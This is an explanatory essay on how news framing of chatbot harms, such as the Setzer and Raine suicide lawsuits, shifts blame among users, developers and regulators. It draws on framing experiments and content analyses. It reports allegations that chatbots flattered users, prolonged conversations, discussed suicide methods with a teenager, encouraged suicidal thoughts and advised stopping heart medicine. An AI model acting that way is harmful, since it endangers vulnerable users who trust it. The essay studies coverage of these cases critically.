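# How news framing of chatbot harms shifts blame between users and developers

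## News frames and the parties who can be blamed

Since 2024 a growing number of American families have sued over deaths and injuries that followed long conversations with chatbots, and reporters have covered the cases widely. A reporter can attribute the harm to the user, the chatbot, the company that built it, or the law, and researchers call the chosen explanation a frame. A common claim is that reporters focus too much on troubled individuals and so draw blame away from the companies.

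The two reports below describe the same harm. The people and figures in them are fictional.

> A retired bus driver spent six days in hospital last month after he stopped taking his heart tablets on a chatbot's advice. Alan Pryce, 67, had chatted with the app most evenings since his wife died in the spring. "He trusted it more than his own doctor," said his daughter Ruth, who found him collapsed in the kitchen. Pryce is back on his tablets and has deleted the app. Ruth wants other families to ask their parents what they are typing at night.

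> In the past year, hospitals in the region treated 41 people who had stopped a prescribed medicine after consulting a chatbot, up from 12 the year before. The three most popular chatbots all answer questions about stopping heart medicine without first asking what else the user takes. None of the companies publishes its safety tests on medical questions. The law does not count general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, so no agency checks them before release. The patients included a 67-year-old retired driver.

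The report on Pryce contains nothing false. It describes his bereavement and his evenings with the app, and readers will probably conclude that a lonely man trusted a machine too much. The only remedies it suggests are deleting the app and having watchful children. It never mentions the company, so readers who wanted to blame it would have to think of it themselves. The report on the 41 patients gives Pryce a single line and leaves readers thinking that companies and lawmakers have something to fix. But it doesn't explain why Pryce stopped taking his tablets, and its figures would not show, for example, whether his doctor had ignored three phone calls.

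### Frames, responsibility and liability

A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a reporter conveys what the problem is, what caused it and who should fix it. In an episodic frame, the reporter tells the story through one event or person, as in the story of Pryce. In a thematic frame, the reporter tells it through the trends, rates, policies and conditions behind many events, as in the story of the 41 patients. The distinction comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, whose book *Is Anyone Responsible?* dealt with television news. In *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), a FrameWorks Institute guide for people who campaign on social issues, Diane Benjamin compares the episodic frame to a portrait and the thematic frame to a landscape. She writes that episodic stories stay within private life and address the audience as consumers who need better information, while thematic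 stories bring in public institutions and address the audience as citizens who might want better policy.

Benjamin wants to persuade campaigners to write thematic stories, and the newspaper samples in the guide illustrate the frames but don't test their effects. The episodic sample on health care follows a young New Jersey father without insurance, while the thematic one covers a policy blueprint in New Hampshire. Because the two also differ in place, events and subject, experiments are needed to find out whether the frame alone changes whom readers hold responsible.

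News stories also differ in what they present as the cause of harm, whether they are episodic or thematic. A personal-responsibility frame attributes the harm to the user's choices or condition, while a product-design frame attributes it to how the company built, tested or sold the product. A reporter can present a single death in an episodic story entirely as the result of bad design, or fill a thematic article with statistics on how many users were already ill. The invented reports conflate the two distinctions, as does much of the argument about chatbot coverage.

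Responsibility also comes in two kinds. Causal responsibility is about who or what caused a harm, while treatment responsibility is about whom people expect to repair or prevent it, whoever caused it. Ruth Pryce did not cause the harm, yet the report on her father leaves prevention to people like her.

Blame is a moral judgement that someone responsible for a harm acted wrongly, and people separate it from causation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to a bank hack, and asked them to rate causality and blame separately from 0 to 100. When the person ordered the hack and the AI carried it out, participants gave the AI 62 for causality but only 47 for blame. They gave the person 82 for causality and 87 for blame.

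Liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it, can exist without blame. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that under strict liability, a court can hold a defendant liable without proof of negligence or ill intent. The article also quotes John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who objects that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of liability without fault, and that imposing it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see in any one case.

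### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths recur throughout the debate. For each, some facts are a matter of record and others are one side's allegations.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the app's developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers do not disclose the terms. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

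Claims about the app's role in the death remain allegations. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain trust and keep children engaged. She said the platform had no mechanism to protect her son or notify an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. The defendants contested the suit, and the parties settled before a trial could test her account.

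Reporters can easily mistake the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) for a finding of fact. In that order, a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the suit. The order recounts Setzer's months on the app in detail, but the judge took Garcia's allegations as true only for that ruling. Judges do this whenever a defendant asks for dismissal before anyone has presented evidence, because the question at that stage is whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

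Garcia complained about remarks that the characters made and about how the company had built the app: it did not confirm users' ages, it had no reporting mechanism, its characters imitated human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content. The judge held that Character.AI counts as a product so far as her claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction also matters for news frames, because it gives a lawyer who wants to use product liability a reason to describe the harm in a product-design frame.

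Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, since September 2024, at first mainly for schoolwork. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they make seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that the death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices": a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, constant prompts to continue the conversation, and availability at every hour. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported.

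No court had settled that dispute by the summer of 2026. In February the judge in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', under the management of one court. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who requested it argued that the common issues outweighed the differences between cases, roughly as a reporter does when moving from an episodic story to a thematic one. In August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, 33 suits had been coordinated, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

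### Who controls what

A story about a chatbot harm can present at least five parties as responsible: the user, the family, the chatbot, the developer and the regulator. Some of them have far more control over events than others.

A user decides what to type, how long to stay and whether to tell anyone about the conversations. Character.AI users can also write a character's name and description, though according to Garcia, the company's programming and training data mostly determine how the character behaves. Youth and illness reduce users' control, so a personal-responsibility frame fits a healthy adult better than it fits a distressed 14-year-old.

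Parents have some control over a child's devices and access to a doctor. According to Garcia's complaint, Setzer's parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. Later they took away his phone. They could hardly respond to conversations they had not seen, and Garcia testified that she still could not read her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets. The defendants nevertheless argued in their motion to dismiss that the complaint contained no facts showing that Garcia had restricted or monitored her son's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. The judge knew of no authority that required a plaintiff to plead such facts.

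A chatbot controls nothing but the words it produces. It did not choose its training or its age limit, it has no money for damages, and no court can summon it, so blaming only the chatbot leaves out everyone who could act on the blame. Reporters still often use agentive language, which presents the chatbot as the one who acts, as in "the chatbot encouraged him". Readers may be receptive to this framing. When Carro and Lagnado changed their story so that the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts, participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42.

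The developer has the widest control. It decides how to train and test the system, what the system remembers, who can use it, what warnings to show and when to release it. After the two deaths, developers announced changes that no parent or user could have made for the whole service. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that in August 2025 OpenAI described plans to refer users to crisis hotlines and to pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced an end to open-ended roleplay for under-18s. But a developer cannot see a user's life away from the screen, and will misjudge some conversations however hard it tries. Who counts as the developer can also be disputed. Google argued that it had neither manufactured nor distributed Character.AI, while Garcia alleged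 that Character.AI's engineers had first built the underlying model at Google.

"Regulator" here covers lawmakers, agencies and state attorneys general. They cannot intervene in individual conversations, but they can set rules for all of them, and they can sue. Garcia asked Congress to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to protect the state product-liability laws that suits like hers depend on. Moore and colleagues report that 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

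### The claim in four links

The claim that news coverage lets developers off is really a chain of four claims:

1. Coverage of chatbot harms is episodic and centred on the user.
2. Coverage of that kind moves readers' blame away from developers.
3. Developers who attract less blame come under less pressure.
4. Developers under less pressure spend less on safety.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, coverage might be episodic without centring on the user. Many stories about chatbot deaths begin with a lawsuit that already names a company as defendant. When the Raines sued, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the parents accused OpenAI of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety. That is one family's story in a product-design frame, and only a count of many articles can show how typical it is.

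Readers might also blame the company regardless of the frame. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm despite its distance from it. Mentioning the developer also lowered their causal ratings of the user, but not of the AI. This gives some support to the idea that leaving the developer out of a story shifts blame from it to the user. But participants read a short vignette about a bank theft that spelled out everyone's contribution. A newspaper reader who already distrusts technology companies may blame the developer even if the article doesn't mention it.

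Companies can come under pressure before the public blames them. The eight attorneys general filed suits that shared the same counsel and long identical passages, and a court will hear such a suit whatever newspaper readers think of the user. Attorneys general are mostly elected, so public opinion probably has some influence on which companies they pursue, but how much is uncertain.

Pressure also doesn't always lead companies to spend more on safety. A company under pressure can hire lawyers, publish reassurances or withdraw a feature, and some of these cost little. OpenAI described its changes in the same month that the Raines sued. The timing is consistent with the idea that pressure works, but the changes could have come from the lawsuit, the press coverage or plans already under way.

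If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the links are independent, the whole chain has only about a 24 per cent chance of being true. The links are probably not independent, so this figure is only a reason for caution. Even if the chain fails, coverage could still harm safety, because a legislator or an investor may act on a story without any change in public opinion.

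The phrase "lets developers off" also assumes that developers deserve the blame. In some cases they may not, and coverage that moved blame from a user to a company would then be less accurate, even if it led the company to spend more on safety.

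## How single-case stories change whom readers blame

The belief that stories about individuals draw blame away from institutions comes mostly from experiments that Shanto Iyengar ran on American television news in the 1980s. Viewers who saw poverty or crime through one person's troubles generally held individuals responsible and excused the government, though the effect was uneven. Later researchers have tested the idea on other subjects, and a large Dutch study of real news coverage found part of the effect reversed.

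### Iyengar's television experiments

*Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (Iyengar, 1987) starts from the observation that people explain national problems without prompting. These explanations matter politically because a voter who thinks the unemployed lack motivation will want different policies from one who thinks the economy has too few jobs.

According to student notes on the 1987 paper, posted in 2008, participants watched seven news stories, of which Iyengar had altered only one. In the unemployment experiment, some viewers saw a report about high joblessness and others saw one about a single unemployed person. Afterwards everyone answered open questions about the problem, and coders sorted the replies by whether viewers held individuals or society responsible. Laziness counted as an individual explanation, while failed government programmes and the state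 of the economy counted as societal ones. Because only one story differed, it was the likely reason if one group gave more individual explanations than another.

The open questions were a good choice because a questionnaire that names a possible culprit, such as "the government" or a company, reminds people that they could blame it. Carro and Lagnado gave such a reminder when they asked people to rate a developer.

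In the best-known result from the experiments, viewers who saw a report on poverty as a general condition held society responsible, while viewers who saw a report on one poor person held the individual responsible. *The Interaction of Priming and Framing in the Mass Media* (Gross, 2007), a master's thesis about coverage of Hurricane Katrina, reports that viewers in these experiments were more likely to blame a poor person who was a single mother, nonwhite or well educated, and more likely to blame society if the person was married, white or had little schooling. So a reporter can change whom viewers blame by choosing a different person, without leaving the episodic frame. Iyengar found something similar in the 1986 General Social Survey, a national interview survey, where the amount of public assistance people thought right for a poor family depended on how the interviewer described the family.

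Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, summarise findings that people blamed failed government programmes, the political climate or economic conditions after thematic reports on poverty, crime and unemployment. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, reported that episodic coverage of terrorism led viewers to individualistic explanations, which stress private actors over government ones. Iyengar concluded that television news weakens the accountability of elected officials.

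But "the individual" refers to different kinds of people in these cases. In a report on poverty, it is the person who suffers. In a report on a bombing, it is usually the bomber, so a viewer who blames the bomber and overlooks foreign policy is not blaming a victim. A chatbot story contains someone who suffered and, on some accounts, someone who did wrong. A private company could count among Iyengar's private actors, so his results do not obviously predict that an episodic story will protect the company from blame.

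In *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Iyengar (1989) had people from Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes on poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. On all four issues, whom people held responsible affected their opinions, regardless of their party, general politics, social class or how informed they were. They generally had a negative view of those they thought had caused the problem and a positive view of those they expected to fix it. If that holds for companies, a story that shows a developer repairing the harm, for instance by announcing new safeguards, could improve readers' opinion of the developer.

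The size of the framing effects is less clear. The 1987 paper reports that television frames significantly influenced people's explanations. Springer and Harwood, looking back at the series, write that the findings went in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Springer and Harwood also cite Shah and colleagues, who in 2004 called Iyengar's findings inconsistent and argued that this was because his episodic and thematic stories differed in two ways at once. The episodic stories showed a specific instance rather than a lasting problem, and an individual's situation rather than social conditions. Either difference could have produced the effect, or the two could have worked against each other.

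### Character and sympathy

Iyengar's explanation for the effect is that viewers who see a person on screen look to that person's character for the cause. A story about an unemployed man shows how he talks and what he does with his day, but not the closed factory or the interest rate. His own qualities are therefore the easiest explanation to find, and they suggest that he is the one who should change. If this is right, a chatbot story that describes a teenager's loneliness at length could lead readers to conclude that loneliness killed him.

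A rival explanation is that single-case stories work through emotion. Readers feel sorry for a person more easily than for a percentage, and may then want something done. Kimberly Gross tested this in *Framing Persuasive Appeals* with two experiments on mandatory minimum sentencing, which sets a lowest prison term by law. Participants read a newspaper column against the practice that either made a general case (the thematic version) or told the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence (two episodic versions). The woman's story engaged readers' emotions more, and readers who felt sympathy and pity were more opposed to the law. Yet after Gross accounted for the emotional effect, the thematic version was more persuasive. So sympathy helped the argument, but something else about the single case weakened it. Some readers may have blamed the woman's character, deciding that she should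 not have broken the law.

Sympathy also doesn't determine which remedy readers want. A reader who pities Alan Pryce may want better warnings on chatbots, more visits from his daughter or a more attentive doctor. Which one comes to mind depends partly on what else the reporter included in the story.

Readers may also argue less with a story than with a set of claims. Springer and Harwood describe a 2011 study by Niederdeppe, Shapiro and Porticella, who gave people messages that stressed external causes of obesity, such as a person's surroundings. Political liberals supported societal solutions more when the message came as a story, because they argued against it less in their heads. Here an episodic frame raised support for collective action, the reverse of what Iyengar's account predicts. The most effective message overall combined a story with thematic material.

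Springer and Harwood tested the character explanation most directly. They randomly assigned 197 American students to read one of four articles. Three contained the same facts and the same number of arguments for abolishing Social Security, the US public pension. In one, the advocate was a 73-year-old chief executive who had chosen to retire after 47 years of work, and in another, a 65-year-old whom memory problems had forced to retire. The third, a thematic article, used statistics and had no central character. A control group read about the genetics of bees. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible older adults and the government are for retirement needs, and how strongly they supported Social Security.

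| Article | Older adults' responsibility | Government's responsibility | Support for Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 4.12 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Retiree with memory problems | 3.87 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Statistics | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.81 |
| Bees (control) | 3.96 | 3.39 | 3.74 |

Both personal stories lowered support for the programme compared with the statistics. Students who read about the chief executive also held older adults more responsible and the government less so, and both views were associated with lower support. Iyengar had proposed this chain of effects, and Springer and Harwood believe they were the first to demonstrate it. But it accounted for a minority of the chief executive story's effect on support, with about 24 per cent running through individual responsibility and about 19 per cent through government responsibility. The story about the retiree with memory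 problems lowered support at least as much, with no significant change in whom students held responsible. Springer and Harwood conclude that Iyengar's focus on responsibility was not entirely warranted.

Students in the control group, who had read about bees, rated older adults' responsibility at 3.96, fairly close to the 4.12 from readers of the chief executive's story. Readers of the statistical article gave a lower rating, 3.62, although the difference from the control group was only marginally significant. The single case therefore mostly left students' existing view of older adults' responsibility unchanged, while the statistical article shifted them away from it. For the government's responsibility, the chief executive's story lowered the rating and the statistical article left it about the same.

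If readers of chatbot stories behave in the same way, whom they blame depends largely on what they already believe. A reader who thinks people should know better than to trust a machine will still think so after reading a story like Pryce's.

The experiment has limits. The participants were communication students with an average age of about 21, and the articles were openly persuasive. The students rated treatment responsibility, meaning who should provide for retirement, and nobody in the articles had done anything wrong. Springer and Harwood meant the chief executive to seem unusual for an older person and the other retiree typical, but students found them equally typical. Their best guess is that the results differed because the chief executive was evidence for the article's argument, whereas a man losing his memory was a reason to keep public pensions.

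### Later tests

Matthes measured how strongly participants tended to explain behaviour by character, then gave them either an episodic text, about a single case, or a thematic one, about trends. The frame affected whom they held responsible. Their usual way of explaining behaviour also mattered, but only among readers of the thematic text. Perhaps a single case supplies its own explanation, so people with different habits reach the same conclusion, while a text about trends leaves them more room to explain things as they usually do.

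Most of this research measures answers immediately after one article or tape, but outside the laboratory people see many stories over months. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, studied this repeated exposure in the Netherlands during the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015, linking a large content analysis of crisis news to a panel survey of 3,270 people. People who encountered more episodic crisis news came to hold individual citizens *less* responsible for the crisis. Thematic news had no effect on how responsible they held citizens. The result contradicts Iyengar's main finding on poverty.

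Boukes's results for politicians are closer to Iyengar's. Episodic news lowered the responsibility people assigned to politicians and thematic news raised it, but both effects occurred mainly among people with right-wing economic views. People on the left may already have held politicians responsible, which would leave less room for the news to change their views.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that blame moves from one party to another. Episodic news led right-wing citizens to assign less responsibility to both individuals and politicians. Some of the blame may have gone to banks, or to nobody. Similarly, a reader who stops blaming a teenager for a chatbot death will not necessarily start blaming OpenAI.

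The Dutch study used real news and a large sample, but people chose their own news, so Boukes could not control who saw what. The crisis may also have been an unusual subject. By 2012, a Dutch reader who read about a family that had lost its income knew that many others had too, and could see the family as an example of the recession. A reader who has never heard of anyone being harmed through a chatbot doesn't have that context.

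People are also more likely to pass on episodic stories. In *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, Aarøe and Petersen gave Danish survey participants a news article about a proposal to cut welfare benefits and asked them to write down what they remembered for a new participant. Every article contained an episodic and a thematic passage, each about 100 words long, which readers in a separate pretest had rated equally coherent and easy to read. When participants passed the article on, they preserved the individual's story better than the figures. Someone who hears about an article from a friend may therefore learn only the personal story.

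Aarøe and Petersen wrote two versions of the article. The version supporting the cuts described Jesper Jørgensen, a 31-year-old who had lived on benefits for 11 years and spent most of each day playing war games online. The version opposing them described Rikke Hansen, a 35-year-old who had also lived on benefits for 11 years, but had three small children, a back injury and problems with anxiety. Both passages are episodic, but the explanation that comes most easily to mind is Jørgensen's character in the first and Hansen's circumstances in the second.

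The newest work supports the idea that single cases hold attention. In *Framed for You* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 395 participants, readers of an episodic article about climate change in Africa listed more thoughts and recalled more facts than readers of a thematic one, but the recall result depended partly on the measure. The effect did not depend on which kind of story people prefer, although the experimenters had expected it to. In *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) report that portraying a party as the victim affects attitudes in many settings. A reporter can portray a user as the victim in either an episodic or a thematic story.

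Reviews of the wider literature suggest that framing effects are likely to be modest. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Springer and Harwood cite a 2007 review of 93 studies on whether health messages work better when they describe gains or losses, which found an average correlation of only 0.03.

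A meta-analysis of this question is under way. In June 2024, the political scientist Lene Aarøe asked colleagues for published and unpublished studies of how personal stories affect attributions of individual and collective responsibility, in *Meta-analysis of episodic frames/exemplars/case reports/human interest frames and responsibility attributions* (2024). Including unpublished work guards against counting only successful experiments. But the rules admit only studies in which the story describes between one and four people, and they exclude stories about events or nonhuman actors. The results will therefore be informative about stories like the one on Alan Pryce, but less so about articles centred on a chatbot or a product launch.

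### Stories with a company in them

Nearly all of these researchers considered two targets of responsibility. Iyengar's coders used the categories of individual and society, Springer and Harwood's students rated older adults and the government, and Boukes reported on citizens and politicians. A chatbot story has at least one more candidate, the developer, which is neither a suffering individual nor a government. Researchers on corporate crises do study blame for companies, but according to *To Blame is Human*, a review of large-scale crises, they have mostly sorted crises by how much the public blames the organisation and have done less to explain how the public reaches that judgement.

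If a story's form and its culprit are separate, as Shah and colleagues' criticism of Iyengar suggests, a reporter can combine them in four ways. The table gives an invented sentence for each, varying the story of Alan Pryce.

| | User at fault | Developer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodic** | "Alan Pryce ignored two warnings on the screen and a letter from his doctor before he stopped taking his heart tablets." | "Alan Pryce stopped taking his heart tablets on the advice of an app whose maker had never tested its medical answers." |
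| **Thematic** | "Most of the 41 patients had ignored printed instructions not to stop their medicine without seeing a doctor." | "Makers of the three most popular chatbots let them answer questions about stopping heart medicine without asking what else the user takes." |

People who complain about chatbot coverage usually compare stories that differ in both form (a single case or a wider pattern) and culprit (the user or the developer). Iyengar also changed both at once when he compared stories about a poor person with stories about national poverty. An experimenter would need to test all four combinations of form and culprit to separate the two effects. Goddard and colleagues came closer to this with car-crash reports, where they changed which road user the sentences focused on and also added background about other crashes.

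Some of the experiments above hold the argument fixed and change only the form, and their results conflict. When the argument was for abolishing a public pension, personal stories persuaded people more than statistics did. When it was against mandatory sentences, the general version persuaded people more once emotion was controlled for. When it was about external causes of obesity, stories worked better among liberals. The form doesn't seem to favour one side consistently. It may matter more whether the person in the story fits the point the writer is making, as Springer and Harwood suspected about the chief executive in their study.

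The top right cell is therefore the important one for chatbots, and Iyengar's poverty experiments had no equivalent. An article about the Raines' lawsuit belongs there if the reporter mostly follows the family's complaint. Readers would feel sympathy for Adam Raine and could direct their anger at a company. Even the tendency to explain events by character could work against the developer, because the Raines also sued Sam Altman personally, which gives readers an individual to judge. Crime coverage also centres on an individual wrongdoer. An article that relies on agentive language about the chatbot fits neither column.

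Even an episodic story that faults the company may lead readers to conclude that one developer behaved badly and should pay the family, without concluding that other developers need rules. Iyengar's distinction between responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for fixing it suggests that researchers should ask about both. After a story like the one in the top right cell, people might blame OpenAI more and still be no more inclined to support safety testing for every chatbot.

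Reporters can partly make up for this by describing several cases. Springer and Harwood cite an experiment by Brosius and Bathelt, published in 1994, in which people judged majority opinion by counting the individuals for and against in an article, and paid less attention to the overall figures. Similarly, readers of an article about three bereaved families may infer that such deaths are common. They could be right or wrong, since a reporter could find three families whether there were 30 cases or 3,000.

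## Whom coverage of chatbot harms blames

Experiments like Iyengar's show how a story can affect readers, but not which stories reporters write. Several teams have now counted parts of the coverage. The best count, of stories about mental-health crises, found that reporters mainly attributed the harm to the chatbot's behaviour and seldom, as far as one can tell from the figures, to the user. Users seem to get more blame when someone else is harmed, as with invented citations in court filings and faked nude images, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

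### The argument that coverage individualises harm

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that public debate treats the harms of AI as failures of personal conduct, which takes attention off companies and governments. They open with the anger of Taylor Swift's fans at her alleged use of AI in a music video, which they compare with criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles.

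Maitra and colleagues see the same focus on users in several areas. Figures for AI's energy use are often given per query or per video, which suggests that the remedy is for people to send fewer queries. After ChatGPT's release, most coverage of its effect on universities was about cheating and misuse by students. Makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, rely on disclaimers. Character.AI reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use apps so misleading that they need such warnings.

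Their argument rests on two further claims. The first is that users cannot easily behave as the warnings ask, because chatbots state errors confidently and suggest follow-up questions that prolong the conversation. The second, drawn from research on climate debate, is that public attention is limited, so talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of policy. The argument depends most on the second claim, because criticism of users need not protect developers if a reporter can cover the user's mistakes and the company's duties in the same story.

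Maitra and colleagues make an exception for lawyers, who they accept have professional duties of their own, and they agree that courts have rightly penalised those who cited invented cases.

The essay offers little evidence about news coverage. It counts no articles, and most of its examples are disclaimers, remarks by executives and social disapproval. A company can try to shift blame to a user without reporters going along with it. When the Guardian covered OpenAI's defence in the Raine case on 26 November 2025, two days after the essay appeared, it made the company's blaming of the user the news. Its headline, which *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites, was "ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology".

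### Seventy-one articles about mental-health crises

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Hudon and colleagues (2026) searched Google News for articles that linked chatbots with suicide, psychosis, self-harm and similar crises. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which covered 36 separate cases. Two coders filled in a fixed template for each article. The articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, 48 of them in American outlets and the rest in Canadian, French and British ones. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 51 articles and Character.AI in 10.

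The coders recorded the main cause that each article gave for the harm. They have an entry for 61 articles.

| Main cause | Articles | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the AI system | 45 | 74% |
| The company or its design choices | 8 | 13% |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 | 10% |
| Regulatory or platform failure | 2 | 3% |

These figures do not fit the idea that reporters mostly blame users. They do not show reporters blaming developers either, since only 8 articles gave the company or its choices as the main cause. The 45 articles in the top row are hard to interpret because readers may assign blame differently. After reading about a chatbot that discussed suicide methods with a teenager, some may ask who built it that way, while others may blame only the chatbot.

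The articles look tougher on companies in other respects. Hudon and colleagues also coded each article's overall frame, and the common frames included regulatory gaps and corporate negligence. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of the 60 articles with an entry. This counts against the crowding-out claim, because these reporters told one person's story and still included a call for regulation. It also complicates Iyengar's contrast between stories about a single case and stories about wider remedies. However, the coders recorded only whether a call appeared, not whether it was in the headline or in a lawyer's quotation near the end.

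Few articles made much of the user's mental health as a possible cause, though doing so would have fit a personal-responsibility frame. Twelve of the 71 articles explicitly reported a history of mental illness, 4 implied one, 8 reported that there was none, and 38 gave no clear information. Only 4 explicitly raised any alternative explanation. Whether or not this made the coverage less accurate, it did not favour the developers.

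Developers may have benefited from coverage of their responses. Of the 60 articles with an entry for the company's response, 27 reported that it had announced safety updates, 9 reported a change of policy, and 4 reported a denial or dispute. In 17, the company made no comment. A reader who learns of new safeguards could finish the article angry at the chatbot but fairly reassured about its maker, which would fit Iyengar's findings.

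Hudon and colleagues included only articles about a specific case, so all 71 tell at least part of their story through a single event, and the review cannot show how common episodic coverage is. An article about chatbot safety rules that described no victim would not have qualified. A report of a suicide would also not have qualified if its author did not know about the chatbot or left it out, and in such reports the dead person's own troubles may be the only explanation given.

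The cases were also unusually sympathetic. Of the 61 articles with an entry for severity, 40 concerned a death, and 21 of the 71 articles concerned a minor. Few reporters would want to blame a child who had died, but they might be less gentle with an adult who lost money on a chatbot's advice. The search did not cover such financial cases.

The results list no category for blaming the user, so they give only a rough upper limit on how many articles did so. Ten articles have no entry for the main cause, and the coders marked 6 as mixed or unclear. If all 16 blamed the user, they would make up 23 per cent of the sample. The share could be higher if the coders, lacking a better option, put some user-blaming articles under the chatbot's behaviour.

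The sample also lacks early coverage. The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but the earliest one in the sample appeared three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, so the first reports on Megan Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 are missing. Of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Coverage before the lawsuits could have blamed developers less.

Three earlier headlines, also cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, point to the technology, though they are illustrations and not a representative sample. In March 2023 Euronews reported that people blamed an AI chatbot for "encouraging" a young father to take his own life. In October 2024 the New York Times asked in its headline on the Setzer case whether AI could be to blame for a teenager's suicide. In June 2025 the same newspaper described people whom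 a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". An August 2025 Guardian headline, published after the Raine suit and cited by Carro and Lagnado, also points to the company. It stated that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts and included the family lawyer's claim that OpenAI "knew it was broken".

Finally, the denominators differ between results because the coders left some entries blank. If none of the articles without an entry blamed the chatbot's behaviour, the 74 per cent would fall to 63 per cent of all 71. On the same assumption, calls for regulation would fall from 85 to 72 per cent. The review's text gives 8 articles without such a call, but its table gives 9, which is the number that adds up. None of this reverses the findings. A larger worry is that 71 articles about 36 cases are not 71 independent judgements, since reporters covering the same death often work from the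 same documents.

### News about AI in general

Studies of wider AI coverage bear on the question less directly, but they include thematic articles, which the review excluded.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed articles about generative AI in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They examined whom the newspapers held responsible for creating ethical problems (causal responsibility) and for solving them (treatment responsibility). The articles attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. This is the opposite of what Maitra and colleagues' work would suggest, though the finding covers only two national newspapers with well-off readers. "Society" is also broad enough to include weak laws and the economy, so attributing a problem to society doesn't necessarily mean blaming a developer.

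Brantner and Saurwein's *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (2021) coded 1,176 articles about robots, algorithms, AI and automation from a random sample of Austrian news published between 1991 and 2018. It found 296 claims that someone was responsible for a problem or ought to solve or prevent it. Of these claims, 44.6 per cent were directed at companies and other economic actors, 23.3 per cent at politicians and the state, 14.5 per cent at society at large, and only 6.8 per cent at individuals, such as users and parents.

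Journalists made 63 claims in their own voice, directing 27 at industry, 15 at politics and only 4 at individuals. Speakers from industry also rarely blamed individuals, doing so in 7 of their 96 claims. Most of their claims were about industry itself, and in 37 they accepted responsibility. The 44.6 per cent is therefore not a measure of blame, because it counts an executive's promise that carmakers will make self-driving cars safe as well as a columnist's angry criticism.

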